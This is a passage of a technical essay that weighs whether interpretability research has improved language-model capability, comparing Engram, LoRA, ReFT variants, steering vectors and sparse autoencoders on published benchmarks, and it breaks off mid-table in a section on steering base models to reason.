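DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published a design that used interpretability both before and after the engineering. The paper, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), starts from the observation that a transformer has no quick way to look up a fixed phrase. It needs several layers to work out what "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to, although the answer is always the same.

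Their module, Engram, stores a large table of learned vectors for sequences of two or three tokens. The model looks up the sequence that ends at the current token and adds the result to the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling and a short convolution, the step is

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v, \qquad \alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{h \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, $d$ is its dimension, and the model computes $k$ and $v$ from the stored vector. If the stored phrase doesn't fit the context, $\alpha$ is close to zero and the model ignores it.

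The experiment compared two mixture-of-experts models, each with 26.7 billion parameters and trained on 262 billion tokens. In one, a table of 5.7 billion parameters replaced some of the experts. Both models used the same number of parameters per token.

| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH, reasoning | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH, mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 |
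| Finding several hidden facts in a long text | 84.2 | 97.0 |

This is a gain in ability for the same training compute. The table can also grow with little slowdown, because the tokens determine which entries are needed, and the model can fetch those entries from ordinary computer memory as soon as it has the tokens. In a separate test, a table of 100 billion parameters slowed generation by less than 3%. But these were research models, and 262 billion tokens is little training by current standards.

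Most of the interpretability work in the paper explains the finished model and didn't change its design. The researchers converted each layer's activations into predictions and found that the Engram model approached its final answer in earlier layers than the model without Engram. Activations at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the other model. When the researchers switched off Engram's table, the model kept 29% of its score on a trivia test but 93% on a reading test, which is good causal evidence that the table holds facts.

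An earlier finding may have done so. Cheng and colleagues support their starting observation with 2024 work by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who had a model describe its own activations at the word "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 4 it described a title held by queens, and only at layer 6 did it describe Diana herself. This suggests that early layers are partly used to rebuild fixed phrases, and that a lookup should come early enough to replace that work.

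But the researchers settled the details by measuring error. They tried the module at each of the 12 layers of a smaller model, and layer 2 was best, with an error of 1.770 against 1.808 for the model without Engram. Splitting the table between layers 2 and 6 was slightly better still. They also trained models that divided parameters differently between the experts and the table, and the best results came from giving the table 20% to 25% of the parameters that a token doesn't use.

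Statistical models based on short sequences of words are also decades older than transformers, and other teams had recently added tables of this kind at the input of a language model. Engram differs mainly in adding the stored vectors at layers after the input, where the model can use context to judge whether they fit. The finding about Diana gives a reason to add them early in the network, but the sweep across layers would have led to the same choice without it.

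Interpretability therefore probably helped motivate Engram, and perhaps the decision to try early layers, but ordinary experiments determined the design. Even this may overstate its role, because researchers write a paper's introduction after they know what worked. The paper doesn't show whether the team read the work on Diana first or looked for an explanation after the table had lowered the error.

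## Editing activations compared with LoRA

ReFT has a clearer origin in interpretability than Engram does. Its developers, who include Potts, took a formula from an interpretability experiment, replaced one term, and used the result to fine-tune models by editing their activations. *ReFT* (2024) concedes that interpretability research "often struggles to contribute directly to improving models", and presents the method as one way to overcome this. The main competing method was LoRA, which did not draw on interpretability.

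### How LoRA works

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the weights and learning a small addition to some of the weight matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $W$ is a frozen $d \times k$ matrix. Training adjusts only $B$, which is $d \times r$, and $A$, which is $r \times k$. The number $r$ is the rank, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the addition. Dividing by $r$ lets engineers change the rank without searching for new training settings each time.

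Keeping $r$ small reduces how many numbers have to be trained. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, $A$ and $B$ together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many, but $BA$ can change $W$ in only eight independent directions. Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

Training also takes less memory. A standard training program stores a gradient and two running averages for each number it adjusts, and LoRA adjusts only the numbers in $A$ and $B$. Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. When they used rank 4 on the query and value matrices, each saved addition took 35 megabytes. A company could therefore store 100 customised versions of GPT-3 in about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes.

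After training, an engineer can calculate $W'$ once and store it in place of $W$. The new matrix is the same size, so the model runs as fast as before. Some earlier methods inserted small extra layers, which slowed GPT-2 by 20% to 30% when it processed one short text at a time.

Hu and colleagues got the idea for LoRA from research on intrinsic dimension, which is the number of values that training has to change. A 2020 study had found that pretrained language models still learned well when training could move their weights only within a small, randomly chosen subspace. Hu and colleagues therefore guessed that the change to each weight matrix would have low rank. Research on intrinsic dimension measures how much a model has to change but doesn't identify which parts do what, so it isn't mechanistic interpretability. They did examine the updates that LoRA learned, but only after designing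 the method.

### From an interpretability experiment to LoReFT

Activation patching swaps in a whole activation from another prompt. The activation at "Colosseum" contains much more than the city, so a successful patch doesn't show which part of it mattered. A distributed interchange intervention replaces only part of the activation:

$$b + R^\top(Rs - Rb)$$

Here $b$ is the activation the researcher wants to change, and $s$ is the activation at the same place when the model processes the other prompt. Both are lists of $d$ numbers. Each of the $r$ rows of the matrix $R$ is a direction in the space of activations. The rows have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Multiplying an activation by $R$ gives its $r$ coordinates along these directions, and multiplying by $R^\top$ turns coordinates back into a list of $d$ numbers. The formula therefore replaces $b$'s coordinates along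 these directions with those of $s$ and leaves the rest of $b$ unchanged.

For example, let $R = (0.6, 0.8)$, $b = (1, 2)$ and $s = (3, 1)$. Along $R$, $b$ has coordinate 2.2 and $s$ has coordinate 2.6. The formula adds the difference, 0.4, to $b$ along $R$, which gives $(1.24, 2.32)$. This new activation has the same coordinate along $R$ as $s$ and the same perpendicular component as $b$.

Researchers find $R$ by training it until the swap changes the model's answer as they predicted, a procedure called distributed alignment search. If swapping a few coordinates turns "Rome" into "Paris", those coordinates help determine which city the model names.

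LoReFT does without the second prompt. Let $h$ be the activation to edit, which frees the letter $b$ for another use. Now replace $Rs$, the coordinates from the other prompt, with $Wh + b$:

$$h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$$

In this formula, $W$ is a learned matrix with $r$ rows and $d$ columns, unrelated to the $W$ in LoRA, and $b$ is a list of $r$ learned numbers. The method calculates new coordinates from $h$ instead of copying them. Training adjusts $R$, $W$ and $b$ so that the model predicts the answers in a fine-tuning dataset, while the original weights stay frozen. The method edits activations at chosen layers, for a fixed number of tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt. These edits affect the answer because later layers and tokens use the edited activations.

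The original experiment meets even the causal definition of mechanistic interpretability, but LoReFT doesn't use any particular mechanism that researchers have found. Training adjusts the directions in $R$ to improve performance on the task, and they may not match any concept a person would recognise. Interpretability contributed the formula and the general finding that a few directions can control a model's behaviour.

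The developers also tested a simpler version, DiReFT, which drops the subtraction and the requirement that the directions be perpendicular:

$$h + W_2^\top(W_1h + b)$$

Both matrices have $r$ rows and $d$ columns. Apart from $b$, DiReFT's edit has the same form as LoRA's addition, and the developers describe DiReFT as LoRA applied directly to activations. An engineer who knew only LoRA could have come up with DiReFT, so the difference between LoReFT and DiReFT roughly measures what the interpretability formula adds.

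LoRA also changes activations. If a matrix receives the input $x$, LoRA adds $\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$ to its output. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) works out when the two approaches are equivalent to first order, meaning roughly that they have the same effect when the changes are small. The main practical differences are that LoRA acts inside each layer and on every token, while LoReFT acts between layers and only on some tokens of the prompt.

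### Counting the parameters

LLaMA-7B, one of the models in the ReFT experiments, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. With rank 8 and one edit per layer, LoReFT has to learn two matrices of $8 \times 4096$ numbers and a list of eight in each layer:

$$32 \times (2 \times 8 \times 4096 + 8) = 2{,}097{,}408$$

The LoRA model used for comparison had rank 32 on five matrices in each layer: the query, key and value matrices, and the "up" and "down" matrices of the multilayer perceptron. A LoRA update needs $r$ numbers for every row and every column of the matrix it changes. The first three matrices have 4,096 of each, while the other two have 4,096 on one side and 11,008 on the other:

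$$32 \times 32 \times (3 \times 8192 + 2 \times 15104) = 56{,}098{,}816$$

LLaMA-7B has about 6.74 billion parameters, so these totals are 0.031% and 0.83% of the model. The published figures are 0.031% and 0.826%. The small difference for LoRA disappears if the model's total includes LoRA's own parameters.

LoReFT therefore trains about 27 times fewer parameters than this version of LoRA, but the ratio depends on LoRA's rank, which is 32 here. Rank-1 LoRA on the same five matrices would train only 1.75 million parameters, fewer than LoReFT. Showing that LoReFT is more parameter-efficient would require showing that low-rank LoRA performs worse.

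### The original results

The developers tested LoReFT on eight sets of multiple-choice common-sense questions, four sets of arithmetic problems, instruction-following, and GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The instruction-following score is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 rated above those of an older OpenAI model. Each of the other scores is an average across one group of tests. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that learns the size and direction of the weights separately.

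| Task | Model | LoRA | DoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | LLaMA-7B | 74.7 | 78.1 | 80.2 |
| Common sense | LLaMA-13B | 80.5 | 81.5 | 83.3 |
| Common sense | Llama-2-7B | 77.6 | 79.7 | 81.8 |
| Common sense | Llama-3-8B | 80.8 | 85.2 | 86.6 |
| Arithmetic | LLaMA-7B | 46.9 | Not given | 42.6 |
| Arithmetic | LLaMA-13B | 51.1 | Not given | 49.6 |
| Instruction-following | Llama-2-7B | 81.5 | Not given | 85.6 |
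| GLUE | RoBERTa-base | 84.7 | Not given | 84.2 |
| GLUE | RoBERTa-large | 88.1 | Not given | 88.2 |

LoReFT did best on common sense and on instruction-following, where it also beat full fine-tuning, which scored 80.9. On GLUE it was about level with LoRA. Most of its lead on common sense doesn't depend on the formula from interpretability research. With LLaMA-7B, DiReFT, a simpler version without that formula, scored 79.0 on common sense, 4.3 points above LoRA, while LoReFT scored 5.5 points above LoRA.

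LoReFT did worse than LoRA on arithmetic, where the model has to write out its reasoning. The largest gap was on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where LLaMA-7B scored 26.0 with LoReFT and 37.5 with LoRA. LoReFT's developers suggest that an edit to the prompt loses influence as the answer gets longer. The average gap was smaller at 13 billion parameters, and they took this as a sign that the method improves with model size. On GSM8K, however, the gap only fell from 11.5 points to 9.4.

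The developers took their LoRA and DoRA scores from earlier papers where they could, which could bias the comparison in either direction. They chose LoReFT's settings without looking at the test questions, and complain that many other researchers tune their methods on the test itself, which would inflate the older scores. The older scores could also be too low, because they don't reflect anything engineers have since learned about using LoRA. DoRA is a fairly small modification of LoRA, so its 4.4-point lead over LoRA with Llama-3-8B may be partly due to poor settings for LoRA.

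The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, and developers have long since replaced all of the models.

### Later tests of ReFT

LoReFT is also weak at maths in newer models. In *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning*, Liang, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on 5,000 examples for each method. The table gives average scores on three easier maths tests and two harder ones.

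| Model | Easier: untuned | Easier: LoRA | Easier: LoReFT | Harder: untuned | Harder: LoRA | Harder: LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 74.6 | 75.0 | 68.1 | 49.0 | 46.6 | 36.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8 | 85.2 | 76.7 | 68.7 | 52.6 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 91.4 | 92.3 | 87.8 | 70.6 | 77.6 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.8 | 92.7 | 85.4 | 83.5 | 84.7 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.4 | 93.3 | 86.5 | 83.4 | 77.2 | 75.3 |

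LoReFT scored below LoRA in all ten comparisons and below the untuned model in nine. Even LoRA lowered half of the averages, probably because these models had already trained on so much maths that 5,000 more examples could add little. The averages on the harder tests are also noisy, since one of the two tests has only 40 problems. But LoReFT's losses on the easier tests, between 3.6 and 8.1 points, are too consistent to be chance.

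Liang and colleagues then looked for the cause in a simpler ReFT method, which rescales each activation and adds a learned vector. They trained a probe to read the value of a number from the model's activations, then pushed the activations in the direction the probe had found. When they pushed hard enough, the model began to make mistakes in four-digit addition. More than 1,000 of the changes fine-tuning had made to the activations exceeded that threshold. The fine-tuned model also started its solutions badly. The untuned model got fewer answers right when it continued from those openings than when it wrote the whole solution itself.

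The remedy was to train on only the beginning of each solution, edit only the first tokens the model generates, and control the size of the added vector. With these changes, Llama-3.1-8B scored 87.2 on the easier tests and 70.5 on the harder ones, above both LoRA and the untuned model. This is a small but direct case of a probe helping researchers repair a training method. On the easier tests, the models improved on their untuned versions by only 0.1 to 2.4 points.

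ReFT does better at teaching a model to follow instructions. *PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes several of ReFT's developers, compared ReFT with LoRA on Llama models that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned. The group used DiReFT because they had found it the most effective version, which suggests that the part of LoReFT closest to interpretability isn't essential. When both methods acted on every token and had roughly equal numbers of parameters, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 52.7 with DiReFT and 49.6 with LoRA. The best LoRA result at any rank was 51.3. On a 1-billion-parameter model, LoRA did slightly better, with a best score of 19.6 against 18.6 for DiReFT.

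Other recent work is mixed. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a position paper on ways of adapting models, rates ReFT as reliable but no better in the data or computing power needed for training. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), rank-4 LoReFT is a competitive baseline on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* introduces a different method, which edits activations after each block of the network and trains 0.04% of a model's parameters. It came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning on average and beat both ReFT and LoRA. The researchers derived the method by comparing activation edits with weight updates, so the result is better evidence for editing activations than for interpretability.

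### How well LoRA performs with good settings

Some of ReFT's early lead may have come from weak LoRA baselines. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tested how closely LoRA could match full fine-tuning, using Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and ranks from 1 to 512. For each setting, the researchers searched for the best learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. LoRA's best rate was consistently about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so an engineer who used the same rate for both would underestimate LoRA.

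With a suitable learning rate, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. It fell behind when the dataset contained more information than $A$ and $B$ could store, and sometimes when engineers processed many examples at once. Hu and colleagues had changed only the attention matrices, but Thinking Machines got much better results by also changing the multilayer perceptrons. Changing only the perceptrons worked better than changing only attention when both methods trained about 0.24 billion parameters.

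In reinforcement learning, even rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning. "LoRA Without Regret" explains this by estimating how much information training provides. If a model attempts 10,000 problems 32 times each, and each attempt yields one bit about whether the answer was right, training provides at most 320,000 bits. Rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store them. Supervised training provides far more information because the model learns from every token of a correct answer.

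*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) also found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning when used to teach a 32-billion-parameter model to write long chains of reasoning. But in *Beyond Low-Rank Parameterization* (2026), rank-8 LoRA averaged 67.5 on six maths tests with Llama-3-8B, compared with 70.6 for full fine-tuning.

*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 12 methods under reinforcement learning. The untuned model scored 40.5, LoRA 42.5, full fine-tuning 44.9 and DoRA 46.6. The main experiments used the same learning rate for every method, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage. The paper didn't test ReFT, but it did test IA³, a 2022 method that rescales activations, which reduced the score to 22.3.

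### Training with very few parameters

LoReFT's 2 million parameters no longer look especially few. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which changes a weight matrix as follows:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_iP_i\right)V^\top$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the strongest directions in $W$, and the main experiments kept only two of these directions. Each $P_i$ is a small, fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which many weight matrices can share.

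Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters (26 bytes). Training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. Supervised training with the same parameter counts reached only 83% and 84%, which would be expected if it provides more information than so few parameters can hold.

The result is weaker evidence of improved ability than the headline suggests. In another experiment in the same paper, the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, and training 13 parameters raised its score to only 91.8%. The two experiments used different settings, so much of the first improvement may have come from correcting how the model presented its answers. The gain across six maths tests was larger, from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 parameters, while full fine-tuning reached 55.2. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already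 had the knowledge needed to solve the problems and that training only had to change its style, for example by making its answers longer. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach similar scores.

Yin and colleagues found that very small updates limit what a model can learn by reinforcement learning. In their tests, VeRA, which trains only scaling numbers around fixed random matrices, scored 40.7, almost the same as no training. This may not conflict with the results of Morris and colleagues, because they searched for the best learning rate at each update size. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds on TinyLoRA because its small updates make it possible to prove limits on how much worse a model will do on new problems.

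TinyLoRA doesn't rely on any finding about what a model's parts do. If random matrices and 13 numbers can produce most of a training gain, a method's low parameter count is poor evidence that its designers understood the model.

Steering vectors are a fairer test of interpretability's contribution, because researchers in the field developed them. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer, which the model adds to the residual stream at every token. Llama-3.1-8B needs only 131,072 trained numbers for this. The vectors often came close to full fine-tuning. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the accuracy of Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B rose from 32.5% to 50.8% with steering vectors, 50.4% with LoRA and 52.4% with full fine-tuning. But LoRA did better than the vectors in 13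 of the 16 comparisons, which covered four models and four combinations of training and test data.

Some of the researchers then studied what such vectors do. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), by Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, a vector trained at only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced over half the gain from full training. It mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt improved the untrained model by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The effect was weaker in Llama, where the favoured word was "Step".

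This is useful interpretability work, but it makes the training gain less impressive. If adding one word to the prompt produces much of the same improvement, the model could already do most of what training appeared to teach it.

### What fine-tuning services offer

Companies that help others fine-tune models have mostly settled on LoRA. Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) describes Tinker, Thinking Machines' first product, as a service for training models with LoRA, so the company had a commercial reason to publish favourable results about the method. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a page in the documentation for its training library, explains how to reproduce those results. According to Thinking Machines, vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running models, can serve many LoRA versions of a model at once. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues had to modify vLLM before it could do the same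 with ReFT.

This is good evidence that engineers find LoRA convenient, but weaker evidence that it performs better. LoRA came out three years earlier, and software support encourages people to keep using it. Even variants of LoRA have trouble becoming as widely used. For example, Morris and colleagues had to work around vLLM because it supported only ordinary LoRA, at rank 4 or above.

ReFT may still make services cheaper. Suppose a company runs a separate version of a model for each of 512 customers. The computer can process all of a prompt's tokens together, but it generates the answer one token at a time, and with LoRA it has to load each customer's matrices from memory at every step. ReFT's developers originally edited only the prompt, and Lanpouthakoun and colleagues realised that this avoids the repeated loading. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, prompt-only DiReFT generated text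 1.9 times as fast as ordinary LoRA.

LoRA can also be applied to the prompt alone, which made it 1.87 times as fast as ordinary LoRA. Nearly all of activation editing's speed advantage on this model therefore came from editing only the prompt. Doing so can also reduce accuracy. In the instruction-following experiment, rank-16 DiReFT's score fell from 52.7 to 49.3 when it stopped editing the answer as well as the prompt.

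### Why beating LoRA would not refute the sceptic

LoRA makes it cheaper to adapt a trained model. It is usually meant to match full fine-tuning, which leading developers can afford anyway. If LoReFT matches LoRA with fewer parameters, it may help small companies, but it doesn't make the best models more capable.

The saving in computation would also be small. For each weight matrix with $N$ rows and $N$ columns, full fine-tuning takes about $3N^2$ multiplications per token: $N^2$ to calculate the output, $N^2$ to pass the error back to earlier layers, and $N^2$ to work out how to change the weights. LoRA skips the last of these for the frozen matrix. Its own matrices add only $6Nr$, which makes the total

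$$2N^2 + 6Nr$$

or slightly more than two thirds of the cost of full fine-tuning. For a matrix of width 4,096 and rank 32, the second term is about 2% of the first. Even a method with no trained parameters at all could therefore save only about 2% of LoRA's computation on that matrix, as long as it still ran the whole model forwards and backwards.

LoRA and LoReFT need similar amounts of memory during training. LLaMA-7B's frozen weights take up about 13.5 gigabytes at two bytes each. If every trained parameter needs 16 bytes, rank-32 LoRA adds 0.9 gigabytes and LoReFT adds 0.03. Switching to LoReFT therefore saves about 6% of the total, and a smaller percentage once the activations are included. The difference matters more for storage. At two bytes per parameter, 10,000 customised versions would take about 1.1 terabytes with LoRA and 42 gigabytes with LoReFT.

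Parameter counts are also a poor guide to the quality of the final model. In the instruction-following tests by Lanpouthakoun and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 13.9 before training and about 50 after training with either LoRA or ReFT. Meta's own instruction-tuned version, which used much more data and several kinds of training, scored 71.3. The choice between LoRA and ReFT made little difference to that gap.

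Supporters of interpretability can fairly count equal performance with fewer resources as a capability gain. By that standard, ReFT has probably produced gains on some tasks, and interpretability's influence on it is easier to document than its influence on any architecture. But the sceptic's claim is about the best models. ReFT would be evidence against that claim if a leading developer used it to get better results than full fine-tuning, or to save enough computing power to train a stronger model. The largest model in any of these ReFT accuracy tests has 14 billion parameters, and LoReFT made that model worse at maths.

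## Steering and sparse autoencoders compared with prompting and fine-tuning

LoReFT learns its directions from the task, whereas in steering a researcher usually first finds a direction that seems to represent something, such as checking a calculation, and then pushes the model's activations along it. If understanding a model's internals is a good way to improve it, steering should sometimes work better than both asking for the behaviour in the prompt and fine-tuning the model on examples of it.

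### How to find a direction and push along it

The simplest steering vector is a difference in means. If $P$ is a set of texts that show the behaviour, $N$ a set that don't, and $h(x)$ the activation at one layer for text $x$, the vector and the steered activation are

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose an activation has only two entries, and the average is $(3, 1)$ for formal letters and $(1, 2)$ for casual messages. Then $v$ is $(2, -1)$, and steering with $\alpha = 0.5$ changes an activation of $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 0.5)$. The vector also includes any other difference between the two sets. If the letters are longer than the messages, it may make the model wordy as well as formal. Researchers therefore try to write pairs of texts that differ in only one respect.

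A sparse autoencoder supplies directions without contrasting examples. Each entry $j$ in its dictionary has a direction $d_j$, which the autoencoder uses to rebuild activations. A researcher can add that direction, or set the feature to a chosen level $c$ whatever its current strength $z_j$:

$$h' = h + \alpha d_j \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h + (c - z_j)\,d_j$$

Before steering a model with a sparse autoencoder, someone has to train the autoencoder and pick the right feature from thousands, usually by reading labels that a language model wrote.

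With either method, steering too weakly has no effect and steering too strongly turns the output into nonsense. Between these extremes, steering can also behave in ways the formulas don't suggest. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. He produced these effects deliberately, so they may be rare in ordinary use, but they show that a vector can steer well without representing a single concept.

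### AxBench

AxBench (2025) compared steering and sparse autoencoders with prompting and fine-tuning. Several of its designers had also developed ReFT. It used the instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and intervened at two layers of each. Its 500 concepts came from the labels of public sparse autoencoders for these models. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept.

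Each method then had to work the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. For prompting, a language model wrote a request to include the concept, and the researchers placed it before the instruction. GPT-4o-mini gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

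An answer that gets zero on any of the three measures gets zero overall. This penalises a method that, for example, adds so much about baseball to a recipe that the answer is no longer a recipe. The researchers used half the instructions to choose each method's strength and the other half for the final score. The table averages the results from the two layers of each model.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
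|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | Not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

ReFT-r1, the designers' own new method, learns one direction per concept from the examples, training that direction both to detect the concept and to produce it. It did far better than the older steering vectors but worse than prompting, which needs no access to the model's internals.

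Prompting tied with LoReFT on the smaller model and was well ahead on the larger one, where the steering methods did barely better than on the smaller model, or worse. A prompt works only as well as the model follows instructions. Developers have worked hard to improve instruction following since these models came out in 2024, so steering probably has to beat a stronger baseline on newer models.

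AxBench also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. The difference-in-means method ranked a text with the concept above one without it 94% of the time. A linear probe did equally well, but its direction scored only about 0.1 for steering, so a direction that detects a concept well may be of little use for making a model produce it.

Later work has partly restored the case for sparse autoencoders. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to certain inputs, from output features, which change the model's output when a researcher adjusts them. The same feature is rarely both. Input features tend to be in early layers and output features in later ones. Since the usual labels describe the texts that activate a feature, someone who chooses by label can easily pick a feature that detects a concept well but steers poorly.

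Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, came close to LoRA's score on AxBench by using labelled examples to select and name the features. This fixes much of the problem but gives up the advantage of needing no labels. LoRA had scored well below prompting on the larger Gemma model, so a method that nearly matches LoRA may still do worse than prompting.

AxBench measures how well a method controls a model's output, such as by making it mention baseball in a recipe, rather than whether the method makes the model more capable. The results are relevant to capability only because a method that can't reliably insert a concept is unlikely to be a precise way of improving a skill.

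### DeepMind's negative results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether they were useful for anything that other methods couldn't already do. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing them on detecting harmful intent in chatbot prompts. They chose this task because they thought autoencoders might have an advantage: a classifier that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up chance patterns in the training data, and so should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

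The team trained classifiers on activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which is text added to get around a model's safety training, and the test set used jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

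An ordinary linear probe on the full activation did best, with nearly perfect results even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe restricted to one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation also did worse than the ordinary probe, which suggests that the autoencoder discards information needed for the task.

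The team's one success was using autoencoder features to find accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as whether they ended with brackets. The team then cleaned up the data. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple baselines could also reveal such faults.

Because of this result and several outside studies, including AxBench, the DeepMind team deprioritised fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought they had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not help a classifier generalise, so the experiment didn't test whether the autoencoder had found the model's real concepts. He also denied that a linear probe counts as interpretability when nobody uses the direction it finds. He thought the result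 was worse news for interpretability as a whole than for autoencoders. A DeepMind researcher replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, it shouldn't be so hard to find good uses for them.

Marks has a point about what the experiment tests, but the reply is more relevant to an engineer who wants a better model, because only the simpler of the two methods worked.

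### Steering with single neurons

A newer result makes the elaborate method look less necessary still. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic, steered open models with single neurons from their multilayer perceptrons. Each of these neurons adds a fixed vector $w_i$ to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is:

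$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i(h)\,w_i$$

Every neuron therefore contains a steering vector, $w_i$, which a researcher can add at any strength without training anything. Shone and Dunlap found that these vectors steered about as well as trained methods. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which fits DeepMind's result.

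Researchers had largely given up on single neurons because one neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looks at what a neuron adds instead of what it responds to. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the author of a Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for Saint John. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

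The vectors needed no extra training because the model had already learned them, but choosing among them took some work. A Claude agent or a similarity search picked neurons using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and an interpretation of what each neuron's output contributes. Steering made the model use a learned vector more than it otherwise would have, but didn't add an ability. The experiments concerned safety applications, so they don't show that steering with neurons can make a model better at mathematics or coding.

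### Steering a base model to reason

The best evidence that steering can raise a model's ability comes from research on reasoning. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared base models with reasoning models trained from them, and tested how much of the difference they could reproduce by steering the base model.

1. They had the reasoning model solve problems, averaged its activations over each sentence, and trained a very small sparse autoencoder on the averages. The autoencoders they used had between 5 and 15 features, which corresponded to steps such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
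2. They ran the base model over the same solutions and found the tokens where the two models would have predicted different words. For each category of step, they trained a vector that moved the base model towards the reasoning model's prediction. A small extra network learned how hard to push.
3. On new problems, the base model wrote the solution while the reasoning model read along. Where the two agreed on the next token, nothing happened. Where they disagreed, the researchers looked up which feature was most active in the reasoning model and added the matching vector to the base model.

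The results depended heavily on how the reasoning model was trained. Some models learned by reinforcement learning on their own attempts, and others by distillation, which here means fine-tuning on solutions that a stronger model had written. The table shows some of the scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, with the share of the gap that steering closed in the last column.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model's score | Gap closed |
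|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% |
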